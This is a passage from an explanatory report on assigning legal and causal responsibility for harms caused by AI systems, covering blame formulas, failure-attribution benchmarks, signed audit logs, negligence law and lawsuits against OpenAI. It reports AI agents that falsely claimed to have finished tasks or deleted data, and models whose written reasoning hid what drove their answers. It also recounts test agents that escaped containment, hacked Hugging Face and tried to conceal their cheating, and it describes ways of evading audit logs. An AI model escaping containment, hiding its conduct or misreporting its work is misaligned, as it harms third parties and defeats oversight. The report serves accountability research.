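The result also depends on how detailed the investigator's model is. In the second arrangement, the answer never reached the pharmacist's queue, so the pharmacist had no chance to miss it. A more detailed model would separate two events: an unflagged answer going straight to the customer, and the pharmacist passing a flagged one. Only the first happened, so in that model the pharmacist's neglect scores 0, for the same reason that Billy does, and the filter scores 1 or 1/2 depending on which hypothetical changes the model allows. In a lawsuit, each side would argue for the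 model that suited it. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the sides would then be arguing about which model better describes what happened. The formula can't settle that argument, though, and it may be the one that matters most to the parties.

The scores also can't divide the damages, because they don't always sum to 1. They sum to 2 when either safeguard would have been enough, and to 6 in the 6–5 election. A court could rescale them, but the developer and the chain would then each owe half under both arrangements, which would erase the difference the scores were designed to capture.

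The basic score also ignores the size of a contribution. Halpern imagines one voter who controls 1,000 votes and can split them between candidates, and another who controls a single vote. If both back the winner, the second voter still scores 1/2. Courts that assign percentage shares of fault also weigh other things, including how careless each party was.

### Blame and what each party knew

The scores so far don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what that person believed before acting. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

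Suppose either the filter or the pharmacist's review would have been enough to stop a dangerous answer, and a manager at the pharmacy chain cancels the review for a day. The manager believes the filter misses 2 per cent of dangerous answers. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer that day, the manager expects the cancelled review to matter only if the filter misses it, so the degree of blame is 0.02. If the developer had warned the manager that the filter misses 40 per cent of dangerous answers about medicines with everyday names, the degree of blame for such an answer would be 0.4.

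If the warning was in the manager's inbox, unread, the manager's degree of blame depends on whether an investigator uses what the manager believed or what the manager should have known. The formula works with either. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. Negligence law generally uses what the person should have known.

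Someone can have a high degree of blame without having done wrong, because the measure by design leaves out the person's intentions and the other options they had. A surgeon whose risky operation was a patient's only hope might score highly if the patient died, yet deserve no criticism.

### Finding the step where agents went wrong

These formulas assume investigators know what happened. That can be hard to establish when several AI agents share a task and pass results to one another over a hundred or more steps. An early error may show up only in the final answer.

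Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find such errors. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It uses a but-for test, in which the model must find the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but found the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

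Several methods published in October 2026 do much better by tracing how information moves between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and follow each error forwards and backwards. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, although it was in the table, so the system answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. DeFA correctly picked step 16. Across all 184 failures, it found the right step in 52.7 per cent, while the same language model found it in 17.9 per cent when given just the full log.

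In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. They report separate results for logs from one hand-designed system and for shorter logs from algorithm-generated systems.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | All 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
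| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 58 from the hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 126 from generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Tracing where information came from is not enough to assign responsibility, because an agent may faithfully pass on another's mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two American presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carried through to the final answer. The paper's method checks whether each agent correctly used what it received. On 1,228 failures, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a model that read the whole log. Knowing which steps depended on which gave mixed results on its own.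 Checking how agents had used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four groups of failures where the paper measured this effect.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, since even the experts had doubts. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3 per cent of the 300 failures they tested from this set. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this figure probably overstates the method's accuracy in a real inquiry.

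Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, examined whether a model's internal activations contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to pick out the faulty step. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B, a small open model, found the right step in 14.3 per cent of the logs from generated systems, while a probe found it in 47.6 per cent. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that locate the error and the parts that write the answer, the model's own score rose to 30.2 per cent.

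The probes learned from labelled failures, so some of their success may reflect patterns in the labels, such as where in a log errors tend to occur. Zheng and colleagues probed only models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger models, using prompting alone, did better than any of these probes. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4 per cent of the logs from generated systems, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 per cent of the logs from the hand-built system. However, these test sets appear to have contained only about 63 and 28 logs respectively.

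An engineer can use a method that finds the right step half the time, because checking a wrong suggestion takes only a few minutes. That accuracy is much too low to justify a finding of fault. Even a correct result identifies only an agent, such as the one that compared the film rankings, and somebody still has to find the person or company responsible for it.

The benchmark also assumes that each failure has a single culprit. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that in 58.7 per cent of the Who&When logs, an agent responsible for checking or coordinating the others did not mention the decisive error and was not labelled as the culprit. Labelling the pharmacy's case this way would blame the assistant and overlook the reviewer.

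### The records an inquiry needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the records that help identify a cause into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. Investigators also need to know what people approved. The case of the agent that paid $9,000 on a $90 electricity bill shows what investigators could learn from each record.

| Record | What it could settle |
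|---|---|
| Versions of the model, the agent's software and its tools | Whether investigators are testing the same system that made the payment |
| Prompts from the company and the customer | Whether the agent had a spending limit, and what the customer asked for |
| Log of each step | Where $90 became $9,000 |
| Tool calls and the replies to them | Whether the billing site sent the wrong amount or the agent misread the right one |
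| Approvals | Whether a person confirmed the payment, and what amount the screen showed |

With these records, investigators can apply the but-for test by experiment. They restore the same versions, correct one step and run the task again. A single rerun proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. But if the agent overpays in 97 of 100 reruns with the billing site's original reply, and in only 2 of 100 with a corrected one, the original reply was almost certainly a but-for cause of the overpayment. Investigators can't run this experiment if the developer has withdrawn the old version of the model and kept no copy.

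The developer and the deployer hold most of these records, and some are sensitive, such as other customers' prompts or the design of a commercial model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that companies either attach them to their incident reports or keep them for investigators to request.

Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI apply, companies will generally have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a loan applicant learned a year later that the bank had used the record of someone with the same name, the bank might already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

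### Audita

A company that keeps its own logs can alter them. Du and Chen, engineers at Duke University, propose a system called Audita to prevent this. They designed it mainly for factories and warehouses where AI models direct fleets of robots made by different companies.

Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, a recorder computes a short code from all the messages and shares it with all parties, including the manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator. If someone later changes a message, the code no longer matches.

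After an accident, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the accident. It grades the remaining causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's score, then reruns the events without each suspected cause to check that the risk of harm falls. The final report lists each agent's duties, whether it breached them, whether any breach contributed to the harm, and how serious the harm was. Audita assesses breach and causation separately, so it can find either without the other.

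Du and Chen tested the system, Audita, on simulated accidents based on patterns from 42 public records of robot accidents. In the 300 cases where nobody was at fault, Audita named nobody, but language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Du and Chen also forged log entries. With unsigned logs, the forgeries got an innocent agent blamed in all 450 trials, but with signed logs they failed verification and did not change the result.

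Signatures can't stop an insider who has a valid key. In another 600 simulated incidents, an attacker arranged its behaviour so that an innocent agent's message would trigger the harm. The innocent agent really did help cause the harm every time, but Audita never found it culpable because the agent had followed its rules.

Audita made no errors in grading five basic accident patterns. Du and Chen built the benchmark and worked out the correct grades with the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so the result shows that the software applies the theory correctly, but not that the theory assigns responsibility fairly. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly less often than the ordinary language-model judges that Du and Chen tested alongside it.

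Findings of culpability also depend on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. An operator that wrote a duty to halt into every supervisor's instructions, without giving supervisors time to carry it out, could make them culpable for most accidents. A formal calculation would then appear to justify what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, where blame falls on people who had little control over the system.

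The record also misses anything that happens outside the message system. In one test, Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination off the record, and Audita failed to trace some of the responsibility, though it did not shift the blame to anyone else. More seriously for accountability, the record begins when the system starts running. It would not include a developer's decision a year earlier to skip a safety test, so investigators would also need the safety case and the company's internal documents.

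Exact reruns require fixed versions of every component, and a customer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't control the versions. Without that control, Audita can offer only statistical evidence. Signed logs are useful even without the rest of the system, because they let a victim's expert and a company's expert argue about the same evidence.

### Why an AI's own explanation is weak evidence

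If the agent is asked why it paid $9,000, the model generates a new explanation from the transcript and the question. It has no stored reason to look up, so a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with what produced the payment.

Agents can also be wrong about what they did. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A signature on such a report would prove which agent sent it, but not that the report was true.

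Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the answer, but it may leave out what mattered most. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to change its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that the written reasoning is complete.

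An explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent writes that it paid $9,000 because the billing site listed unpaid debts, investigators can look for those debts in the site's reply. If the debts are there, investigators can delete them from the reply, run the task again and see whether the agent pays $90.

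## When inadequate testing counts as fault

Suppose investigators find that the pharmacy's assistant failed because nobody had tested it on everyday names for medicines. A court still has to decide whether leaving out that test was careless, because negligence law requires only reasonable care and no company can test every possible question.

A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

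1. **Duty.** The defendant had to take care not to harm people like the claimant.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
3. **Causation.** The breach led to the harm.
4. **Damage.** The claimant suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate.

Strict liability removes the need to prove breach.

When a product injures its user, the manufacturer's duty of care is rarely in doubt. In MacPherson v. Buick, a 1916 case in New York's highest court, a wooden wheel collapsed and threw the driver out of the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and sold the car through a dealer, but the court held that it owed the driver a duty of care. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the wheel's weakness, and Buick had not made one. A business that builds a product on another company's AI model is in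 much the same position as Buick.

Causation is harder to prove, because a missing test matters only if it would have exposed the fault and led the chain to fix it. English courts ask both what the defendant would have done with the result and what it should have done, so the chain could not escape liability by saying it would have ignored the result. A claim can also fail if it is unclear what the test would have exposed. In Valentine v. Baxter, a 1999 case about breast implants, a California appeal court refused to recognise a separate duty to run long-term tests when nobody knew what those tests would have shown.

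Claimants in AI cases have an advantage if the developer has kept the same version of the assistant. An expert can then ask it the questions that testing missed in an afternoon, whereas nobody can go back and run a ten-year study of an implant.

### The Hand formula

The best-known way of judging breach comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose, drifted into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving the barge unattended was careless if

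*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. Hand put no figures into the formula. He decided that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours.

Economists usually take *P* to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a $200,000 test would remove a 1 per cent chance of $50 million in harm. The test prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is careless. If it would remove only a 0.1 per cent chance, it prevents $50,000 of expected harm and the company can reasonably skip the test. At 0.4 per cent, the expected harm prevented equals the cost of the test. Judges usually just tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, so the formula is more useful for explaining the standard than for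 predicting verdicts.

When a company hurries its testing, the parties may also disagree about what counts as a burden. Suppose the test would delay a launch by two weeks, and the developer would lose $10 million in sales to a rival. If those sales count, the burden is $10.2 million and the developer can skip the test at either probability. But the rival earns most of that money, and customers still get a similar product. The fairer calculation includes only what customers lose by waiting. Otherwise every company in a race could use its rivals' haste to excuse its own.

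The formula is least useful for catastrophes. If the possible harm is $10 billion, a $200,000 test is worth running if it lowers the chance of that harm by at least 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model that precisely, so a court could not use the formula to decide when a developer had tested enough.

### When only the test would reveal the danger

A developer seldom knows the probability of harm before it runs the test. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that its model has a serious flaw, and that a flawed model would have a 1 in 5 chance of causing the $50 million harm. The overall risk is 1 per cent, as before, so the expected harm is $500,000. Retraining the model would cost $1 million, so the developer need not do it without evidence of a flaw. But suppose a $200,000 test would reliably find the flaw. The developer would pay for the test and, one time in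 20, for retraining, which comes to $250,000 on average. That is half the expected harm, so the test is worth buying even though the developer expects it to find nothing.

A court would use the chance of a flaw that a reasonable developer would have estimated from the earlier incidents and published research it could have consulted. It would do so even if a developer that never looked for flaws said it honestly believed the chance was 1 in 1,000, which would make the expected harm only $10,000.

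Before deciding whether to run the full test, the developer could also have had the pharmacy's staff spend a day asking the assistant about medicines in everyday words. If that cost $5,000, it would pay for itself by removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $50 million harm. A developer that never searched will struggle to argue that even this was too expensive. Ignorance should therefore excuse a developer only if it searched sensibly and found nothing. If nobody in the industry had reason to suspect a certain kind of failure, no reasonable developer would have known what to test for, and a victim who relied on negligence would get no compensation.

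### Defective designs and missing warnings

Americans injured by AI products usually claim that the design was defective, that the maker failed to warn them, and that the maker was negligent. A missing test can support each claim.

Many American courts call a design defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. The pharmacy's supplier, for example, could have built an assistant that refers customers to a pharmacist whenever it doesn't recognise a medicine's name. In California a claimant can instead show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Claimants there have had another option since a 1978 case about a loader that overturned. If they show that the design caused their injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would be difficult for a developer with no test results.

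Makers must also warn of dangers that they knew about or should have known about, and testing affects what they should have known. But a warning doesn't always make up for a bad design. Small print saying that the assistant may make mistakes would not help a customer who had no reason to doubt this particular answer, and the supplier could have prevented the error cheaply. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would make both grounds of liability part of federal law for AI systems.

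### What documents can prove

Judges and juries need a standard to measure a company's testing against. A safety statute is the strongest standard, and many American courts treat an unexcused violation of one as negligence in itself. Complying with the statute usually helps the defendant but does not settle the case.

Industry practice also counts as evidence, but a whole industry can be careless. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), another of Hand's cases, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held the owners liable anyway because the sets were cheap and useful. AI developers who show that their rivals test no more than they do are in a similar position.

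A company's own policy can also be used as evidence against it. If a developer's rules call for three months of safety testing and it allows one week, a jury can consider that when deciding whether the developer was at fault. Most courts don't treat the policy as the legal standard, because a company that promised only a day of testing would then be safer from lawsuits than one that promised three months and completed two.

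Internal warnings are stronger evidence of what the company knew when they are specific. An engineer who writes "the assistant doesn't understand 'blood thinner'" has identified the fault that injured the customer. A general warning such as "we are moving too fast" is weaker evidence, because somebody probably says that before every launch, including successful ones.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

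Regulators expect a company to put safeguards on an AI system it buys from someone else, as the case against the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the chain of doing so without reasonable safeguards.

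According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single suspect in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. The FTC said that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked whether its supplier had. One supplier's contract expressly made no promise of accuracy. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where White residents were.

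A simple test would have shown why accuracy mattered. Suppose a system wrongly matches one shopper in 1,000. A store with 2,000 shoppers a day would get 14 false alerts a week. If one real suspect came in each week and the system always recognised them, 14 of every 15 alerts would be about the wrong person. Staff who knew this would hesitate before searching anyone.

The FTC sued under the FTC Act rather than for negligence, but the legal test was similar. A practice is unfair under the Act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Shoppers could not avoid a system they didn't know about, and the benefit of catching thieves was smaller if most alerts were false.

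Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the facts. It agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The company disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme that it had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier. A pilot is often the right way to test a system, but not if staff act on the system's results as though someone had already checked them.

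### The suits against OpenAI

The best-known allegation of hurried testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch the model before Google announced a rival product. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. In 2024, it said that it had not cut corners on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

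Even if the Raines prove that the testing took a week, they will have to connect this to the death. A longer test would have helped only if it had looked for the right problem. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. Testers might have missed this in three months of short conversations but found it in a week of long ones. The family's case will be stronger if they can show that OpenAI had reason to test long conversations and left them out. OpenAI's statement dates from 2025, so it doesn't show what the company knew when it launched the model.

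Many other families and users have sued since. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of them, announced three more cases in October, one about a 15-year-old who died by suicide and two about adults who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The group alleges negligence and defective design, and expects the cases to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another October suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. That claim resembles the pharmacy example, because a developer could easily test how a chatbot answers questions about stopping common medicines.

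OpenAI has a better argument about foreseeability when a user harms someone else. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI may be right that it could not have foreseen this shooting, but a developer does not need to foresee a particular crime to test how its model responds to people who talk about violence.

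State governments have mostly sued on different grounds. Florida did so on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that these eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception for calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also say OpenAI moved from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

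The quality of the testing matters less in a deception case than in a negligence case. A company that tested badly would not have deceived anyone if it had said so. A company could also test well and still mislead parents by ignoring the results in its advertising, so a win for the states would not necessarily mean that OpenAI's testing fell below a reasonable standard.

These claims were still allegations at the end of October 2026, and no report through early December shows that a court has decided whether OpenAI's testing was adequate. The Florida case has advanced only on procedure. In September a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

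### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's testing itself caused the harm. The company was measuring how well its agents could hack, and ran them with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's systems two days later, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Liu reports that Painter of METR told the Senate that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed some days later that its models were responsible.

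Switching the safeguards off was not necessarily careless, because a developer can't learn how much a model could help a hacker by testing only a version that refuses. It is harder to judge whether the containment was strong enough for agents whose task was to find weaknesses in computer systems. A developer liable for poor containment can still run the test if it first pays for better isolation.

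OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, which suggests that it was hard to foresee. But the company was testing for hacking ability, so it must have thought that the agents might have some. Its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May, though this came to light only after July. If OpenAI's staff knew about that attack before they started the July test, they would find it much harder to say that nobody could have expected the next one.

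Hugging Face might also struggle to prove damage. Many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the company's main loss may be what it spent investigating the intrusion and securing its systems.

The first lawsuit over the break-in came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST wants a court order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. It is not asking for damages. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

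LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over unlawful business practices. The unlawful practice it alleges is a breach of the state's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission or causes someone else to. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST claims OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In its complaint, LASST cites their decisions to disable safeguards and to give the agents tasks that the agents could not solve as intended.

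A California law in force since January helps LASST by preventing a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Air Canada, which seemed to argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, could not use that defence in California today. But the law doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents would do, and a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

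In federal law, a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it, so a missing test is far from enough. A manager who suspected that the agents were getting out and told staff not to check the logs would meet that standard, but one who never thought about the logs would be careless at most. It is hard to argue that OpenAI was avoiding knowledge when it was running a test to find out what its agents could do, though it may have avoided learning how strong the containment was.

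### Laws that require intent

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, it would have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. The law is harder to apply when nobody told the agents to break in. One provision covers people who recklessly cause damage, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could use it against a company that disabled safeguards and left a connection to outside networks.

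A weakness of this argument is that the recklessness in that provision concerns the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university and military networks and caused more damage than he expected. But Morris released his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI, as far as anyone has shown, wanted its agents to stay inside the test.

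The same problem can arise in health care fraud. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After some months the agent starts sending the government inflated bills. Health care fraud is a crime only if someone commits it "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital knew what the agent was doing.

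A court could instead ask whether a human who did what the agent did would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that this comparison will become harder to make as agents do things no person could. The Hugging Face agents, for example, took about 17,000 actions in under two days. Even if a jury decided that a person who did the same would be guilty, it would still have to decide who was guilty in the agents' case.

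Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, which has not become law, would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill's operators are the people and businesses that run an agent, roughly the same as deployers and users. The bill has a separate test for each group, which a Taiwanese news report describes (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

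| Rule | What a prosecutor or claimant must show | Can a company plead ignorance if it never tested the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The CFAA's existing recklessness provision | Someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission and recklessly caused damage | Probably, because nobody meant to access the computer |
| The bill's test for operators | The operator knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking | Usually, unless the court treats wilful blindness as knowledge |
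| The bill's test for developers | The developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to use reasonable safeguards | No, if a reasonable developer would have tested it |

It is sensible to treat operators and developers differently. A small business that uses an agent to collect price quotes can't easily test whether the agent can break into a supplier's server, but the developer can. The words "should have known" also mean that a developer gains no advantage by skipping the test, since it would be in the same position as one that ran the test and ignored the result. If the rule had applied in July, the argument over OpenAI's role as developer would have been about the safeguards, because the company plainly had reason to suspect that its agents could hack.

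The test for developers is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had announced a higher one, under which AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Under a negligence standard, an engineer could go to prison for failing to think of a test, and experience with air traffic controllers suggests that engineers who fear prosecution will report less. Congress could keep "should have known" for civil claims and require recklessness for criminal charges. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified in September, proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack, according to LaCasse.

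### Whether testing creates evidence against the careful

When a company tests its product, it creates a record of the product's faults that a claimant's lawyer can later present to a jury. This happened to Ford in a California case over the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Jurors saw the results of Ford's crash tests and heard that the company could have made the car safer for a few dollars. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

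Ford deserved little sympathy, since it knew of the danger and sold the car anyway. But juries can also be hard on careful companies. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said yes. When others judged the same decision after learning that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Kip Viscusi found in 2000 that mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before deciding against it. Both experiments used invented cases, and real jurors hear more evidence and discuss it with one another.

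Companies can have little financial reason to test a product if the test records would help victims prove negligence. Suppose an untested product has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 million in harm, and victims can prove negligence half the time. The company expects to pay $100,000. Testing would cut the chance of harm to 1 per cent, but victims could use the test records to prove negligence every time. The company would still expect to pay $100,000, so it would gain nothing from testing, even though testing would prevent $100,000 of expected harm.

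The best solution is to make it more expensive not to test. If a company skipped a test that a reasonable company would have run, a court could presume that the test would have found the fault. In this example, a company that skipped the test would then expect to pay $200,000, and testing would save it $100,000. The California court in Valentine v. Baxter rejected a similar presumption, but that case concerned years of medical research. The presumption would be fairer for an AI model that the developer still has, because the developer could rebut it by running the test.

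Lawyers who advise AI companies recommend documenting safety decisions rather than keeping fewer records. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company that tests with weakened safeguards should record its risk assessment, the containment it relied on and who approved the decision, because this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, gives deployers similar advice and warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as a sign of inadequate safeguards. Both write for companies that might be sued, so they have no reason to exaggerate the benefits of documentation to the public.

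American courts generally don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because a company might otherwise put off the repairs. The German court in Hamm, by contrast, used a cosmetic practice's later fix as evidence that the practice could control its chatbot. Courts should not extend the American rule to tests that a company ran before release, because the results show what the company knew when it decided to sell the product.

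A careful company can protect itself better by recording its reasons along with its test results. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers find 300 faults, fix 290 and leave ten for the next version. If one of the ten injures a customer, a bare list of known faults looks damning. The list looks less damning if the chief pharmacist wrote beside that fault, before launch, how often it occurred, how much harm it was likely to do and why it could wait. A jury may still decide that the reason for waiting was a bad one.

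## How fault is divided among developer, deployer, user and victim

Suppose a jury decides that the supplier of a pharmacy chain's AI assistant tested it too little, that the chain ignored a warning, and that the customer should have read the leaflet. The jury then assigns each of them a percentage of the fault. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these percentages have to add up to 100. Apportionment rules convert the percentages into damages. In the United States these rules differ from state to state, and they can matter more to the victim than the percentages do.

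### One loss under different rules

A jury might put 98 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss on the user of an AI system, 1 per cent on the deployer and 1 per cent on the victim.

A victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation, depending on the jurisdiction. Under pure comparative negligence, the award falls by the victim's share of fault, so a victim who is 1 per cent responsible for a $100,000 loss can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which survives in four states and the District of Columbia, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Most states reduce the award by the victim's share of fault, but award nothing once that share reaches 50 or 51 per cent.

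Other rules determine what each defendant owes. Under several liability, the deployer owes $1,000, the user owes $98,000, and neither has to pay the other's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $99,000 from the deployer, which can then try to recover $98,000 from the user.

If the user can pay, several liability and joint and several liability leave everyone in the same position. If the user has no money, the victim gets $1,000 under several liability, while under joint and several liability the deployer pays 99 times its own share.

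Some states instead divide an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties, in proportion to their own fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 California case in which the two parties who could pay had 10 and 40 per cent of the fault. The court raised their shares to 20 and 80 per cent. In the $100,000 example, the victim and the deployer are equally at fault, so each would bear half the loss.

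| Rules | Victim receives if the user can pay | Victim receives if the user has no money | Deployer pays if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
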